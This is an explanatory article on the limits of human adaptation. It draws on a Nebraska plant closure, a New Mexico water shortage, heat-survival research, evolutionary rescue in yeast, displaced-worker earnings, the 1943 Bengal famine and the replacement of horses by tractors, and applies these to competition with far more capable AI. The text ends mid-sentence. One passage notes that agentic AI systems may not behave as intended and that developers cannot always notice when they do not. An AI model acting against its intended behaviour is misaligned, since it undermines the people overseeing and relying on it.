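# The limits of human adaptation: which harms people cannot adjust to, and what competition with far more capable AI would mean

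## What does it take to adapt to a change?

The limits of human adaptation are the points past which people can no longer protect what they need by adjusting to a change. Climate scientists have done much of the work on these limits. Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to borrow their terms, because AI may also change the conditions people live under faster than institutions can respond. Two small American towns that each lost something they depended on show what adjusting involves.

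In November 2025 the meat company Tyson Foods announced that it would close its beef plant in Lexington, Nebraska, in January 2026. The plant employed about 3,200 people in a town of about 10,000. *Nebraska community faces uncertainty after Tyson closure*, an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports that a community foundation and an anonymous donor set up a relief fund for bills and food, and that residents ran training sessions at the library and the community college. Some workers began commuting to other towns, and others moved to Columbus, Nebraska, or Garden City, Kansas. John McCoy, an economist at the bank, estimated from research on earlier mass layoffs that unemployment in the surrounding county might rise from 3% to 27% within three years, though he called the exact effect uncertain.

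Lexington had been through a plant closure before. The manufacturer Sperry New Holland, which had employed about 900 people there at its peak, shut its factory in 1985, according to Nebraska Public Media's *As Tyson closure looms, Lexington prepares for a future* (2025). City leaders spent years looking for a buyer and found a beef packer, whose business Tyson later acquired. The town's population nearly doubled between 1990 and 2000. It is unclear whether Lexington can recover again. In October, Mohler's *Lexington City Council ratifies purchase of real estate from Tyson Foods* (2026) reported that the city was buying about 420 acres of farmland and the wastewater facilities from Tyson, but not the plant itself. By November, the emergency relief had grown into a long-term revitalization effort, according to the Lexington Clipper-Herald's *Community Relief efforts evolve into long-term revitalization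 initiative* (2026).

After years of drought, the wells in Estancia, New Mexico, were running dry by the summer of 2026. Pskowski (2026) reported in *New Mexico town, detention center face water shortage* that the town had declared an emergency and was hauling in water. It also cut its sales to its largest commercial customer, an immigration detention center, which began trucking in its own water. The Washington Post's *A desert town may run out of water* (2026) describes another town whose reservoir is effectively empty. That town relies on water that communities with more senior legal rights are not using, and its mayor checks a website every morning to see whether there is any.

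A laid-off worker can replace one wage with another, but nothing can replace water, so Estancia has to fetch it from a place that still has some. Both towns rely on the loss being local, with other employers still hiring and other wells still full.

### Adaptation and prevention

Adaptation means adjusting to a change so that it does less harm. Prevention means acting on the source of the harm so that the change is smaller or does not happen. Persuading Tyson to keep the plant open would have been prevention, while the relief fund and the long commutes are adaptation. In climate policy, cutting carbon dioxide emissions is prevention (climate scientists call it mitigation) and building a sea wall is adaptation.

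*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI. Prevention covers any control over which AI systems developers build, who gets access to them and what the systems will refuse to do. Adaptation takes the existing AI systems and their spread as given, and changes other parts of society to reduce the resulting harm.

The case for adaptation rests largely on the falling cost of building AI. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least an estimated $4.6 million in computing, and two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed. A government can supervise a handful of large developers, but supervising every small one would be impractical and, according to Bernardi and colleagues, undesirable. Users can also strip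 the safeguards from some models cheaply, and restrictions block good uses as well as bad ones. For example, a model that lacks knowledge of virology is less useful to terrorists, but also to medical students. Bernardi and colleagues therefore propose adaptation in addition to prevention.

They sort adaptive measures by where each one interrupts a chain of events: an AI system is developed, it spreads, someone uses it in a harmful way, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm has wider effects. Avoidance measures make the harmful use harder or more costly. Defence measures are meant to stop the use, when it does occur, from causing the initial harm. Remedy measures limit the wider effects once the initial harm has happened. The table gives two of their examples.

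| Measure | Deceptive emails that criminals write with AI | High-stakes decisions that institutions leave to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Companies make staff contact details harder to find | Regulators restrict automation in some roles until systems prove trustworthy |
| Defend | Staff learn to recognize the emails, and few of them can open sensitive files | The law requires human oversight of certain decisions |
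| Remedy | Companies keep some false documents on their servers to mislead thieves | Government agencies remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles |

Another of their remedies is to pay people who lose their jobs to AI more than they had earned, which would leave them better off, at least financially.

To arrive at any such measure, a society must go through a cycle of three steps. First, it identifies and assesses a risk. Next, it looks for and compares possible responses. Then it carries out the chosen response and measures how well it works, which leads back to the first step. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this well. They point out that the cycle can be very slow, since governments and the public took decades to act against smoking after the harm was widely understood.

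### The four means to adapt

The cycle of measuring whether a response worked, and trying another if it did not, requires survivors. The long campaign against smoking could continue after its early failures because most people outlived them, but the victims of a harm that kills everyone it affects cannot try a second response.

Carrying out a response also takes money, tools and working institutions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, reports in its *Summary for Policymakers* that a shortage of finance constrains adaptation in every region. The shortage can be self-reinforcing, because climate damage uses up funds and slows the growth that would have paid for further protection.

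Adapting also takes time. According to the IPCC's *Adaptation Opportunities, Constraints, and Limits*, strong warming is hard to adapt to because of its speed as well as its size. Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that if AI caused a major disruption of the labour market and it continued unchecked, the resulting poverty and unrest could be harder to deal with than the first job losses would have been.

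Finally, searching for a response helps only if one exists. Dow and Berkhout (2013), in *Understanding and Reducing Loss and Damage Associated with Adaptation Limits*, imagine a farmer on an island where the rising sea is making the soil and water salty. If there is other work on the island, the household can give up farming and stay. If not, the household may move away, losing its community but perhaps gaining better schools and health care. People who have no such option, or who refuse to give up what they have, stay where they are, and their losses grow.

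People can therefore adapt to a change only if they are still alive, have resources they can use, have enough time, and can reach a livable alternative. This grouping by means is this reference's own, and climate researchers use different ones. For example, *A new dynamic framework is required to assess adaptation limits* (Juhola, Bouwer and colleagues, 2024) uses four kinds of objective that a society tries to secure: basic needs and rights, the ecosystem functions that human survival depends on, financial and technological capacity, and just and democratic government. That paper treats good government as a goal in its own right, while the grouping here treats it as a way to get resources to people or give them more time.

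A law can give workers more time to adapt. Tyson's workers had about two months between the announcement and the closure. In April 2026 Nebraska enacted a law that requires employers with more than 100 workers to give 90 days' notice of closings and mass layoffs. Lexington residents had helped collect signatures for it. Savings and relief payments also give a family more time to look for work before it has to sell the house. But even a year's notice would not help a meatpacker if no employer within reach, in any trade, were hiring.

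How well a town can adapt also depends on its size. Tyson cut a shift at its plant in Amarillo, Texas, too, affecting more than 1,700 workers. But Amarillo has over 200,000 people and several other large employers, so it can adjust to the loss far more easily than Lexington can.

### Where adaptation reaches its limit

*Limits to adaptation* (Dow, Berkhout and Preston, 2013) defines a limit as the point at which no adaptive action can secure an actor's objectives from intolerable risks. The IPCC's *Glossary* has almost the same definition but also includes the needs of a system, such as an ecosystem. Juhola and colleagues note that the definition has gone largely unchallenged. Applying it is harder because one has to decide who the actor is and what that actor cannot tolerate.

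In the IPCC's usage, an actor may be a person, a community, a company or a government agency, and one actor's adaptation can harm another. Tyson was adapting when it closed the Lexington plant. The US beef herd was the smallest in more than 70 years, meatpackers were losing money, and the company wanted to shrink a beef business that had lost more than $1 billion in 2025. A worker who moves to Garden City for a job has also adapted, but Lexington loses a resident and its shops lose a customer. Javier Ramirez, who retired from the plant after 34 years and whose family runs a restaurant in Lexington, told Nebraska Public Media that many people would leave and that the restaurant would make it hard for him to follow them.

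Calling a risk intolerable is a value judgement. For Dow and Berkhout, a risk is intolerable when, despite efforts to adapt, it breaches a norm that a society has settled on, such as safe drinking water, or a value such as the continuity of a culture. When the soil turns salty, a farmer who wants to keep farming reaches a limit, but one who only wants to feed the household is far from one as long as there is other work. Anyone who claims that people could or could not adapt to advanced AI also has to choose an objective, because people might keep enough to eat and still lose their say in how the economy and the state work.

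The IPCC also distinguishes soft limits from hard ones. At a soft limit, options may exist but are not currently available, usually because of a lack of money, institutions or technology. A coastal town that cannot afford a sea wall has reached a soft limit, and a grant could help it get past that limit. At a hard limit, no adaptation can avoid the intolerable risk. Some warm-water coral reefs have already reached hard limits. People can reach them too, for example when heat exceeds what the human body can bear.

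The distinction is about what could be done in principle. A subsidy that could move the limit next year makes little difference to a family that runs out of food this month. Evidence on where such limits lie for human societies is thin. Juhola and colleagues cite a review of 1,682 papers on adaptation, of which only about one percent gave detailed information about soft or hard limits. Most of the well-documented hard limits concern ecosystems, so arguments about whole human societies have to rely more on theory and historical cases.

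### AI as a change to adapt to

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every kind of work humans can do. Some definitions are weaker. The charter of the AI company OpenAI, which Bernardi and colleagues quote, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The difference matters for adaptation because, under the weaker definition, people may still do some work better than AI. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

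As of December 2026, AI systems can do a great deal of skilled work, though they do not yet match people at everything. The strongest operate as agents, pursuing a goal through many steps on a computer with little supervision, sometimes in large teams. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. At the leading AI companies, they write most of the code and do a growing part of the research. Developers have only imperfect methods for making them behave as intended and for noticing when they do not.

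Lexington's workers could look for jobs in North Platte, an hour's drive away, because a beef plant there still employed people. Given suitable machines, an AI system able to do every kind of work could do those jobs too, and it could enter many trades and towns at about the same time. But it could also make goods so cheap and plentiful that people needed far less income to live well, or could live on payments of the kind Bernardi and colleagues describe. Whether people could adapt depends on which of the four means to adapt, if any, competition with such systems would remove. Wages are the resource most households live on, the pace of AI progress determines how much time they have, and a livable alternative requires land, energy and a tolerable climate. Remedies depend on who holds power by then, because an agency can remove a harmful AI decision-maker only if people still control the agency.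 If people lost enough of these means at once, their survival would be in doubt.

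## When does a change become impossible to adapt to?

A change becomes impossible to adapt to when it takes away one of the four means to adapt and people cannot get it back in time. This can happen when conditions exceed what the human body can tolerate, when losses mount faster than people can adjust, or when people lose something they cannot replace, such as the only drinking water within reach. Researchers have measured the body's limits in heat chambers and have used yeast cultures to test whether adjustment can keep pace with loss. They have less evidence on the loss of resources that have no substitute.

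### The body's limit in heat

A resting person produces about 100 watts of heat and has to shed it to keep a steady body temperature. In hot weather, most of that heat leaves through sweat, which cools the skin as it evaporates. Sweat evaporates more slowly in humid air, so researchers often describe heat by its wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth with air blowing over it. Evaporation keeps this reading far below the air temperature when the air is dry, but the two are equal when the air can hold no more moisture.

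Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, used this measure to derive a limit for all humans. The body's core stays near 37°C, and the skin has to be at about 35°C or cooler for heat to flow out to it. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet or well ventilated the object is. At wet-bulb temperatures above 35°C, the heat a person produces therefore builds up until the core reaches a lethal 42 or 43°C. People can endure this for a few hours at most. Sherwood and Huber put the survivable peak wet-bulb temperature at about 35°C over six hours, and said this estimate might be off by a degree or two.

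The highest wet-bulb temperatures Sherwood and Huber found anywhere on Earth were about 30 or 31°C, roughly 5°C below this limit. In their simulations, these peaks rose by only 0.75°C for each degree of global warming, so it would take nearly 7°C of warming to make even a few small zones uninhabitable. With 11 or 12°C of warming, such zones would include the places where most people now live. But the calculation assumed a naked person resting in the shade, doused with water, in a gale, and they warned that it probably overestimated what people could tolerate in practice.

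Chamber experiments have since shown by how much. Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, had volunteers swallow a thermometer capsule and pedal very gently in a T-shirt and shorts. Every five minutes the researchers raised the temperature or the humidity, until the volunteer's core temperature began to climb. The 24 volunteers were aged 18 to 34, according to Penn State's *Humans can't endure temperatures and humidities as high as previously thought*. Their core temperature began to climb at wet-bulb temperatures of 30 to 31°C in humid conditions, but at only 25 to 28°C in hot, dry conditions, because the hotter air heated their skin faster and they did not sweat more to make up for it.

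Huber later helped explain the gap. In *Why not 35°C?* (2024), Vecellio, Huber and Kenney point out that the volunteers' skin warmed to between 36 and 38.5°C instead of staying at 35°C, that sweating levels off as the body heats up, and that clothes slow evaporation. They expect warming of as little as 1.5 to 2°C above preindustrial levels to expose large populations in South and East Asia, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa to heat that the body cannot offset.

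Losing heat balance is not the same as dying, however. The volunteers also lived in Pennsylvania and were not used to such heat, while people who live with it develop some protection. The chamber had little wind and no sun. More wind might have helped the volunteers, and sun would have made things worse.

A later experiment tested whether researchers were interpreting the threshold correctly. Twelve volunteers took a similar test, then returned to spend up to nine hours just above their own threshold, at 42°C and 57% humidity. Their core temperatures rose without levelling off, according to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*. The news outlet Grist reported that the researchers estimated heatstroke would follow after about ten hours.

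Age lowers the limit further. *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults* (Wolf, Cottle and colleagues, 2023) compared 51 young adults with 49 older ones, whose average age was 71. The older adults appeared healthy, but they lost their heat balance in cooler and less humid conditions than the young adults did.

Researchers can't test lethal heat on people in a chamber, so they model it. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (2023), by Jennifer Vanos and colleagues, puts the survival limit at wet-bulb temperatures of 25.8 to 34.1°C for young adults and 21.9 to 33.7°C for older adults, depending on conditions. In 2026 Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied this model to six past heat waves, as Brown (2026) describes in *Phoenix's July 2023 heat wave never came close to the 35°C wet-bulb*. Phoenix, Arizona,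 had 31 days in a row of at least 110°F (43°C) in July 2023. According to the model, a person over 65 resting in direct sun would have faced deadly conditions in 24% of all six-hour periods that month. In Larkana, Pakistan, one period in 2015 would have killed even people aged 18 to 35 in full sun, according to Mother Jones' *Nonsurvivable* (2026). These figures are estimates from weather records, not counts of deaths. If they are roughly right, some people have already reached a hard limit that scientists once expected only after 7°C of warming.

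### What air conditioning changes

Most Phoenix residents survive the summer because they don't spend six hours at a time in the sun. About 95% of homes there have air conditioning, according to *Who Can Avoid the Heat?* (2026). Air conditioning keeps people in cooler air without changing how much heat their bodies can survive. Still, about a quarter of the area's heat deaths happen indoors, in places without working cooling.

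Sherwood and Huber doubted that air conditioning would be enough for most of humanity. Demand for power would rise sharply, billions of people could not afford it, and air conditioning would not protect outdoor workers or most livestock. They warned that power failures would become life-threatening.

In *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (2023), Brian Stone of the Georgia Institute of Technology and colleagues simulated such a failure, a blackout lasting several days, during past heat waves in three US cities. For Phoenix they used one from 2006, when afternoons averaged 113°F (45°C) for five days. In the simulations, the blackout more than doubled heat deaths in all three cities. They estimated that 3% of people in Atlanta and more than half of those in Phoenix would need medical attention. About 13,000 people in Phoenix would die, according to Wyoming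 Public Media's *Blackouts during heat waves could have dire public health consequences, study shows* (2023).

Phoenix fares so badly partly because it relies on air conditioning, Stone told Axios for *Heat wave and black out would hospitalize half of Phoenix residents* (2023). Air conditioning also keeps people from getting used to heat, as Vecellio and colleagues note, so they are less prepared when it fails. The number of major US blackouts more than doubled between 2015–16 and 2020–21, and most came in summer, when demand for power peaks. Juhola and colleagues expect societies to reach their limits mostly in this way, when several hazards strike together or in quick succession.

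### The race between decline and adjustment

Extreme heat can kill within hours, but many other changes do their damage slowly, and survival depends on how fast those affected adjust. Biologists have studied this in populations of animals, plants and microbes. When conditions worsen so much that each generation is smaller than the last, the population heads for extinction. The few individuals that cope better leave more offspring than the rest, and if their descendants take over soon enough, the population recovers. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, describe the fall and recovery in population size as a U-shaped curve.

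In 1995 the biologists Richard Gomulkiewicz and Robert Holt approached this question by comparing two times. The first is how long a population takes to shrink to a size at which bad luck, such as a single harsh winter, could wipe it out. The second is how long natural selection takes to make the population grow again. The population is likely to survive only if the second time is shorter.

A population that starts at *N* and shrinks by a fraction *d* each year has *N*(1 − *d*)^*t* members after *t* years. It therefore reaches the dangerous size, *F*, after ln(*F*/*N*) / ln(1 − *d*) years. Suppose that *F* is 100 and that adaptation takes 60 years.

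| Starting population | Yearly decline | Years until 100 are left | Number left after 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 44 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 90 | 461 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 66 | 180 |

A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10% a year reaches the floor after about 44 years, so the adaptation comes 16 years too late. At 5% a year it has about 90 years, which is enough. Starting with ten times as many members adds only 22 years, while halving the rate of decline adds about 46. Slowing a change is a form of prevention, and in this example it makes adaptation possible.

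Numbers help in another way, because a larger population is more likely to contain an individual that can cope. Take a plant that lives for one year, and suppose that one seedling in 100,000 has a mutation that would let it thrive in the new conditions. A population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10% a year will produce about 90,000 more seedlings before it dies out. The chance that at least one of them has the mutation is 59%. For a population of 1,000 it is only 9%. (The true odds of rescue are lower, since a lone mutant may die before it reproduces.)

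Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez of McGill University tested the theory on yeast in 2009. They exposed hundreds of populations of different sizes to concentrations of salt that normally kill yeast, and estimated how often rescuing mutations occurred. Some populations recovered, sometimes within 25 generations. But a population had to be above a clear threshold size, large enough to contain resistant cells and survive chance losses. In a later experiment, a robot tended more than 2,000 yeast populations for months. According to McGill University, the odds of rescue depended on how severe and how fast the change was, and on whether the yeast had been exposed to salt before.

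Population size also affects survival in bacteria. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* (2013) reports that 3 of 47 small populations survived an antibiotic, compared with 25 of 48 populations that had 7.5 times as much culture to grow in.

Evidence from the wild is much weaker. As *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (2025) explains, extinction depends partly on chance, so researchers would have to watch many populations for many generations. When a wild population recovers, it is also hard to tell whether it evolved or conditions eased.

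People adapt mainly by learning, inventing and changing their rules, which can be much faster than evolution, so we can't use yeast to estimate how long a human society would need. But when something runs down while people prepare a response, we can still compare how long it will last with how long the response will take. A family with $10,000 in savings and a shortfall of $1,000 a month has ten months to find a new income. If retraining takes a year, the family runs out of money two months before the first paycheck.

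### Losing the resource itself

Hunting and disease kill animals but leave their habitat in place, so the survivors can multiply once the killing stops. Clearing a forest reduces the number of animals that can live there. If 10,000 animals occupy 1,000 square kilometres of forest and loggers leave only 5 square kilometres, the remaining forest has room for 50 animals at the same density. That is below the floor of 100, however healthy the animals are. Breaking up a forest can do similar harm with less clearing. If roads and fields divide 1,000 animals among 20 isolated patches, each patch holds 50, and each group can die out on its own.

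Logging and fragmentation can damage forest biodiversity more than climate change does, according to *Avoiding 'hard' limits to adaptation* (2022), a paper by the geographer Jon Barnett for the UNEP (UN Environment Programme) Copenhagen Climate Centre. In many wetlands, people have caused more change by diverting water than by warming the climate. Barnett counts these as soft limits because people could stop logging or diverting water.

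Fresh water on small islands is the closest human parallel. Low coral islands have no rivers, so islanders depend on rain and a thin layer of fresh groundwater that floats on salt water. Drought shrinks this layer, and waves that wash over the island can make it salty. According to Imperial College London's *Can we adapt to all current and future climate impacts?* (2024), which draws on the IPCC, scarce fresh water may become a hard limit that makes small islands uninhabitable if global warming goes above 1.5°C. The global average for 2024 was already above that level, though a single year is not enough to establish the long-term trend.

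Estancia can truck in water from elsewhere, but an island needs ships or a desalination plant. If neither is available, the islanders have to leave. They would survive as individuals, and in that sense would have adapted, but they would have lost their home and perhaps their country. Anyone who wanted to keep living there would have reached a limit to adaptation.

### How a soft limit turns into a hard one

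Protecting the coasts of the Marshall Islands would cost an estimated $9 billion, according to the UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre. This cost is a soft limit because the money exists. The United States, which is legally responsible for the islands' security and has military facilities there, has committed to building ten aircraft carriers at $13 billion each. Coastal protection would cost about 7% as much as the ten carriers. Barnett therefore argues that the cost is a matter of political choice rather than absolute scarcity.

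He adds that soft limits become hard ones when no one ever overcomes them, because most remedies work only if they arrive in time. A sea wall protects a village if the builders finish it before the sea makes the wells undrinkable and the families move away. The same wall built ten years later would cost as much but protect no one. The deadline can be much shorter in a heat wave. Imperial College London gives the example of a city that cannot afford cooling centres. If people die there in July, a grant that arrives in September is too late to save them.

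Adaptation depends on whether the remedy arrives before the loss becomes permanent. A change can therefore become impossible to adapt to even when the remedy is well known and its price has not changed, because the people who could pay for it wait too long.

### The objection that technology keeps moving the limits

Inventions have overcome many limits that once seemed fixed. People without clothes or fire could not have lived through an Arctic winter, and astronauts now live for months in orbit, where there is no air. Researchers sometimes misjudge where a limit lies, but they can err in either direction, and in the case of heat, experiments have lowered the estimated limit. Past inventions therefore do not show that every hard limit is only a soft limit for which no one has yet invented the remedy.

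The objection is nevertheless strongest for heat. *Thermoelectrically Elevated Hydrogel Evaporation for Personal Cooling under Extreme Heat Stress* (2025) describes a wearable cooler that pumps heat from the skin into a wet gel. The heat warms the gel, so its water can keep evaporating in air too humid for sweat to cool the body. This is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because the device uses electricity to move heat where it would not flow on its own. With such a device, or an air-conditioned room, a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C need not be deadly. The limit then depends on the supply of power, and it stays the same for a farm worker who has neither the device nor an air-conditioned room.

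Technology can help a population adapt in time by slowing its decline or speeding up its adjustment. If an invention cut the time needed to adjust from 60 years to 40, the population of 10,000 that shrinks by 10% a year would be saved with four years to spare. The same invention would be useless if it came in year 70. People have invented their way out of past trouble, which is some reason to expect them to do so again, but we can't infer from this how soon they would. Past successes are also overrepresented in what we know, because groups that ran out of time left no descendants to report it.

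A shortage of fresh water may not be a hard limit on adaptation. Desalination plants already turn seawater into drinking water in many dry countries, and with enough energy and money they could do so on a small island. The islanders would then depend on fuel or solar panels, shipped-in spare parts, and continued funding. Desalination also would not stop the sea from flooding their land.

Lost habitat is the hardest case for the objection. People can replant a forest, but that does not bring back the species that died out when it was cut down. They can often replace what they got from an ecosystem, for example by building coastal defences or finding other work. That protects their income, but it does not help the animals that lived there or the people who valued the place itself.

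## What happened to people and animals that lost their livelihood to a stronger competitor?

Machines have been taking over human work for more than two centuries, and most people in industrial countries have ended up richer. Average pay is now many times what it was in 1800. In 1900 about 40% of American workers farmed, and today fewer than 2% do. Farmers' children found work in factories, and later in offices, shops and hospitals.

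Warnings that workers replaced by machines would stop finding new jobs have so far been wrong. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with the horses that tractors had replaced, and in 1982, when US unemployment passed 10%, he saw joblessness rising from one business cycle to the next. But unemployment soon fell, and apart from a brief spike in the 2020 pandemic it has stayed below its 1982 peak. The typical worker's pay has grown since 1979, though only slowly.

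People kept finding work partly because the amount of work is not fixed. When machines make something cheaper, customers often buy more of it, so the industry may still need many workers. If customers spend less on it, they have money left for other things, which somebody has to make. Both effects help workers only as long as workers can do something more cheaply than a machine. The effects can also be slow. By common estimates, British wages barely rose in the first decades of the 19th century, although output per worker was growing.

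### Who bore the cost of automation and layoffs

Rising average pay does little for someone who has lost their job. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) measured how much such people lose, using official wage records for 5% of employees in Pennsylvania for every quarter from 1974 to 1986. The workers studied had all spent at least six years with one employer. The study compared people who left firms that had shrunk by more than 30% with similar people who kept their jobs. These firms cut so many jobs that few of the people who left could have lost theirs through poor performance.

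Six years after leaving their jobs, the displaced workers still earned about $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25% of their former earnings. Their pay had begun to slip three years before they left, and three years after they left it had almost stopped recovering. Factory workers who moved to another sector lost 38%, while those who found another manufacturing job lost about 20%. Jacobson and colleagues estimated that the average loss would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had had as strong a labour market as Philadelphia.

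The study left out some of the worst cases, because it included only people who earned something every year. About a fifth of long-serving workers who left their firms never had wages in Pennsylvania again, though some of them had retired, moved away or started a business. The records also did not distinguish layoffs from quits. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* (Birinci, Park and See, 2023) used Canadian data that did, and found larger and more lasting losses after layoffs. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009) matched the work histories of Pennsylvania men with death records up to 2006, and found higher death rates among those who had been displaced.

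Later studies have mostly put the lasting loss at 15 to 25%, according to *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025). Some estimates are higher. The Center for Retirement Research's *Is Unemployment Worse for Black Workers?* found that across three US recessions, both Black and white workers who lost their jobs ended up earning 30 to 40% less than workers of the same race who kept theirs. Black workers were more likely to lose their jobs, and had earned less to begin with.

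Losses also vary widely between individuals. Hanushek and colleagues examined every firm closure in West Germany from 2000 to 2005. The most common loss over five years was only three months' pay, and about a quarter of the workers gained. A minority lost so much that they raised the average loss. The workers who did well switched occupation, industry or region right away. Those who did badly eventually switched about as often, but later, and they moved between unstable, poorly paid jobs. Even colleagues of similar age and education in the same job fared very differently, so it is hard to predict who will need help.

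Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2025), in *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses*, likewise found that displaced workers who spent little or no time jobless lost no earnings on average, while those with long gaps had large and lasting losses. Employers may be quickest to hire people who would have done well anyway, so this doesn't prove that finding work quickly is enough by itself to protect people. Joblessness after a layoff is common. Of the 3.3 million Americans who lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025, 66% were working again in January 2026, 18% were unemployed and 16% had left the labour force (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026).

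### How people can starve when there is food

A worker in a rich country who finds no new job can usually still eat, thanks to savings, relatives or public benefits. *Poverty and Famines*, by the economist Amartya Sen (1981), describes what happens to people who have none of these. Its theory starts from the observation that people can starve even when there is enough food.

In Sen's theory, a person's endowment is whatever they own, including their ability to work. They can turn it into other things by working for a wage, growing crops, selling goods or claiming benefits. Their entitlement is the range of goods they could lawfully obtain in these ways, which may be far less than they deserve. If that range doesn't include enough food, the person starves unless somebody gives them some or they break the law.

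A labourer who has only their labour to sell, and who works *d* days at a daily wage *w* when food costs *p* per kilogram, can buy at most *dw*/*p* kilograms. A person's entitlement to food can collapse because their endowment shrinks, as when a farmer loses land or a worker falls ill, or because that endowment buys less food when work disappears, wages fall or food prices rise. Food prices can rise even when the harvest is normal, if other people have become richer and buy more.

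Osmani's *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* describes how Sen applied this to Bengal, a province of British India where famine killed two to three million people in 1943 and 1944. Japan had just taken neighbouring Burma, and the government was printing money to pay for part of its heavy war spending. Near the town of Bolpur, a day's wage bought about 2.5 kilograms of rice in December 1941. By May 1943 the wage had risen by about a third, but the price of rice had risen more than fivefold. A day's wage then bought about 0.6 kilograms, which had to feed a household, including on days without work.

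People who sold services or goods other than food were in similar trouble. By the summer of 1943, a barber in Bolpur got less than a fifth as much rice for a haircut as in 1941. Many fishermen also lost their boats, because the authorities removed the larger ones so that Japanese forces couldn't use them in a possible invasion. Peasants and sharecroppers were safer because they could eat the rice they grew. Sen used a survey of 386 villages to estimate how many families in each occupation became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944.

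| Main occupation | Families that became destitute |
|---|---|
| Fishing | 9.6% |
| Transport | 6.0% |
| Husking rice | 4.7% |
| Farm labour | 4.6% |
| Crafts | 3.8% |
| Trade | 2.2% |
| Peasant farming and sharecropping | 1.3% |

The gap was much wider in five villages in the badly hit district of Faridpur, where 52% of farm labourers' families became destitute, compared with 18% of peasants' and sharecroppers' families. Forty percent of the labourers' families were wiped out.

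A new trade does not always provide a living. Women could easily take up rice husking when a household lost its other income, and the number of families living on it rose by about two-thirds between 1939 and 1944. Like the successful German workers, they had changed occupation, but husking paid so little that many became destitute anyway.

But in Calcutta, the provincial capital, the government and employers guaranteed food to more than a million workers because the city's factories supplied the war effort. Starving villagers walked to the city and died in its streets. Sen called this a boom famine in *Food, Economics and Entitlements* (1985), because the economy was expanding while much of the rural working class lost its ability to buy food.

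### How far had Bengal's food supply fallen?

Historians still argue about whether Bengal had enough food during the 1943 famine. Sen calculated that the rice supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. After adding wheat and allowing for population growth, he still found about 9% more grain per person than in 1941. He argued that the official figures did not fit the official explanation that a severe shortage caused the famine.

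Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, gives several reasons to think Bengal's rice shortage was real. In February 1943 the agriculture minister estimated rice production at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. Other officials blamed hoarding, but their searches found very little hidden rice. In Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah, 2,850 officers inspected homes and shops for two days and found practically no illegal stocks. If hoarding had caused the high prices, traders would have sold their stocks once a good harvest arrived, and prices should have fallen further than they did.

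The quality of the 1942 harvest is also in doubt. The historian Mark Tauger cited evidence that brown spot, a fungal disease, had damaged it. Sen replied that this evidence came from research stations in only two of Bengal's 27 districts. His own figures are uncertain too, because nobody carried out a sample survey of Bengal's rice crop until after the famine. Even if his total is right, Bengal had little food to spare. Ó Gráda calculated that 9 million tons of rice a year, close to Sen's total for rice and wheat, would give an adult man about 0.45 kilograms a day, or fewer than 2,000 calories.

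Bengal is therefore poor evidence that millions can starve when food is plentiful. The evidence that people's occupations affected their chances of survival is much stronger, and it does not depend on the size of the harvest. The dispute does affect the remedy. If Sen is right, sharing out Bengal's own grain might have been enough, but if there was a real shortage, the province also needed imports.

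There was food outside Bengal. In June 1943 rice in one Bengali market cost almost five times as much as in Larkana, in the Indian province of Sind. But neighbouring provinces restricted exports, and the British war cabinet refused to divert ships to bring enough grain from overseas. Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies because elections and a free press push governments to act. In Bengal, wartime censorship limited the press, and Bengalis did not elect the ministers in London who controlled the ships.

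### Why horses lost their work

Leontief's horses had also survived a long period of mechanization. Demand for horses held up as trade grew, although a horse could pull about 50 times as much on a canal as in a cart and some people had expected canals to put horses out of work. Railways did destroy some horse-drawn services. Between Liverpool and Manchester, the number of coaches fell from 29 a day to one within about three years of the line's opening in 1830. But passengers and freight still had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses working in transport in England quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

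The internal combustion engine was different because it could eventually do nearly everything a working horse did. Early tractors were too large and clumsy to weed between rows of growing crops, and in 1915 a farm magazine assured readers that tractors would only relieve horses of their heaviest work. The Farmall tractor, introduced in 1924, could work among the crops, but most US farms in 1940 still had horses or mules and no tractor. The number of horses in the United States had fallen about 70% from its peak by 1950, and about 85% by 1960.

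The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this did not save farm horses, because a horse also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time. Once a horse's work was worth less than the cost of keeping it, a farmer saved money by not replacing it. Relatively few horses went straight to slaughter. In 1940, when the number of horses and mules on farms fell by 314,000, inspected slaughterhouses killed about 19,000. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor but bred too few young ones to replace them.

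Workers have several protections that horses lacked:

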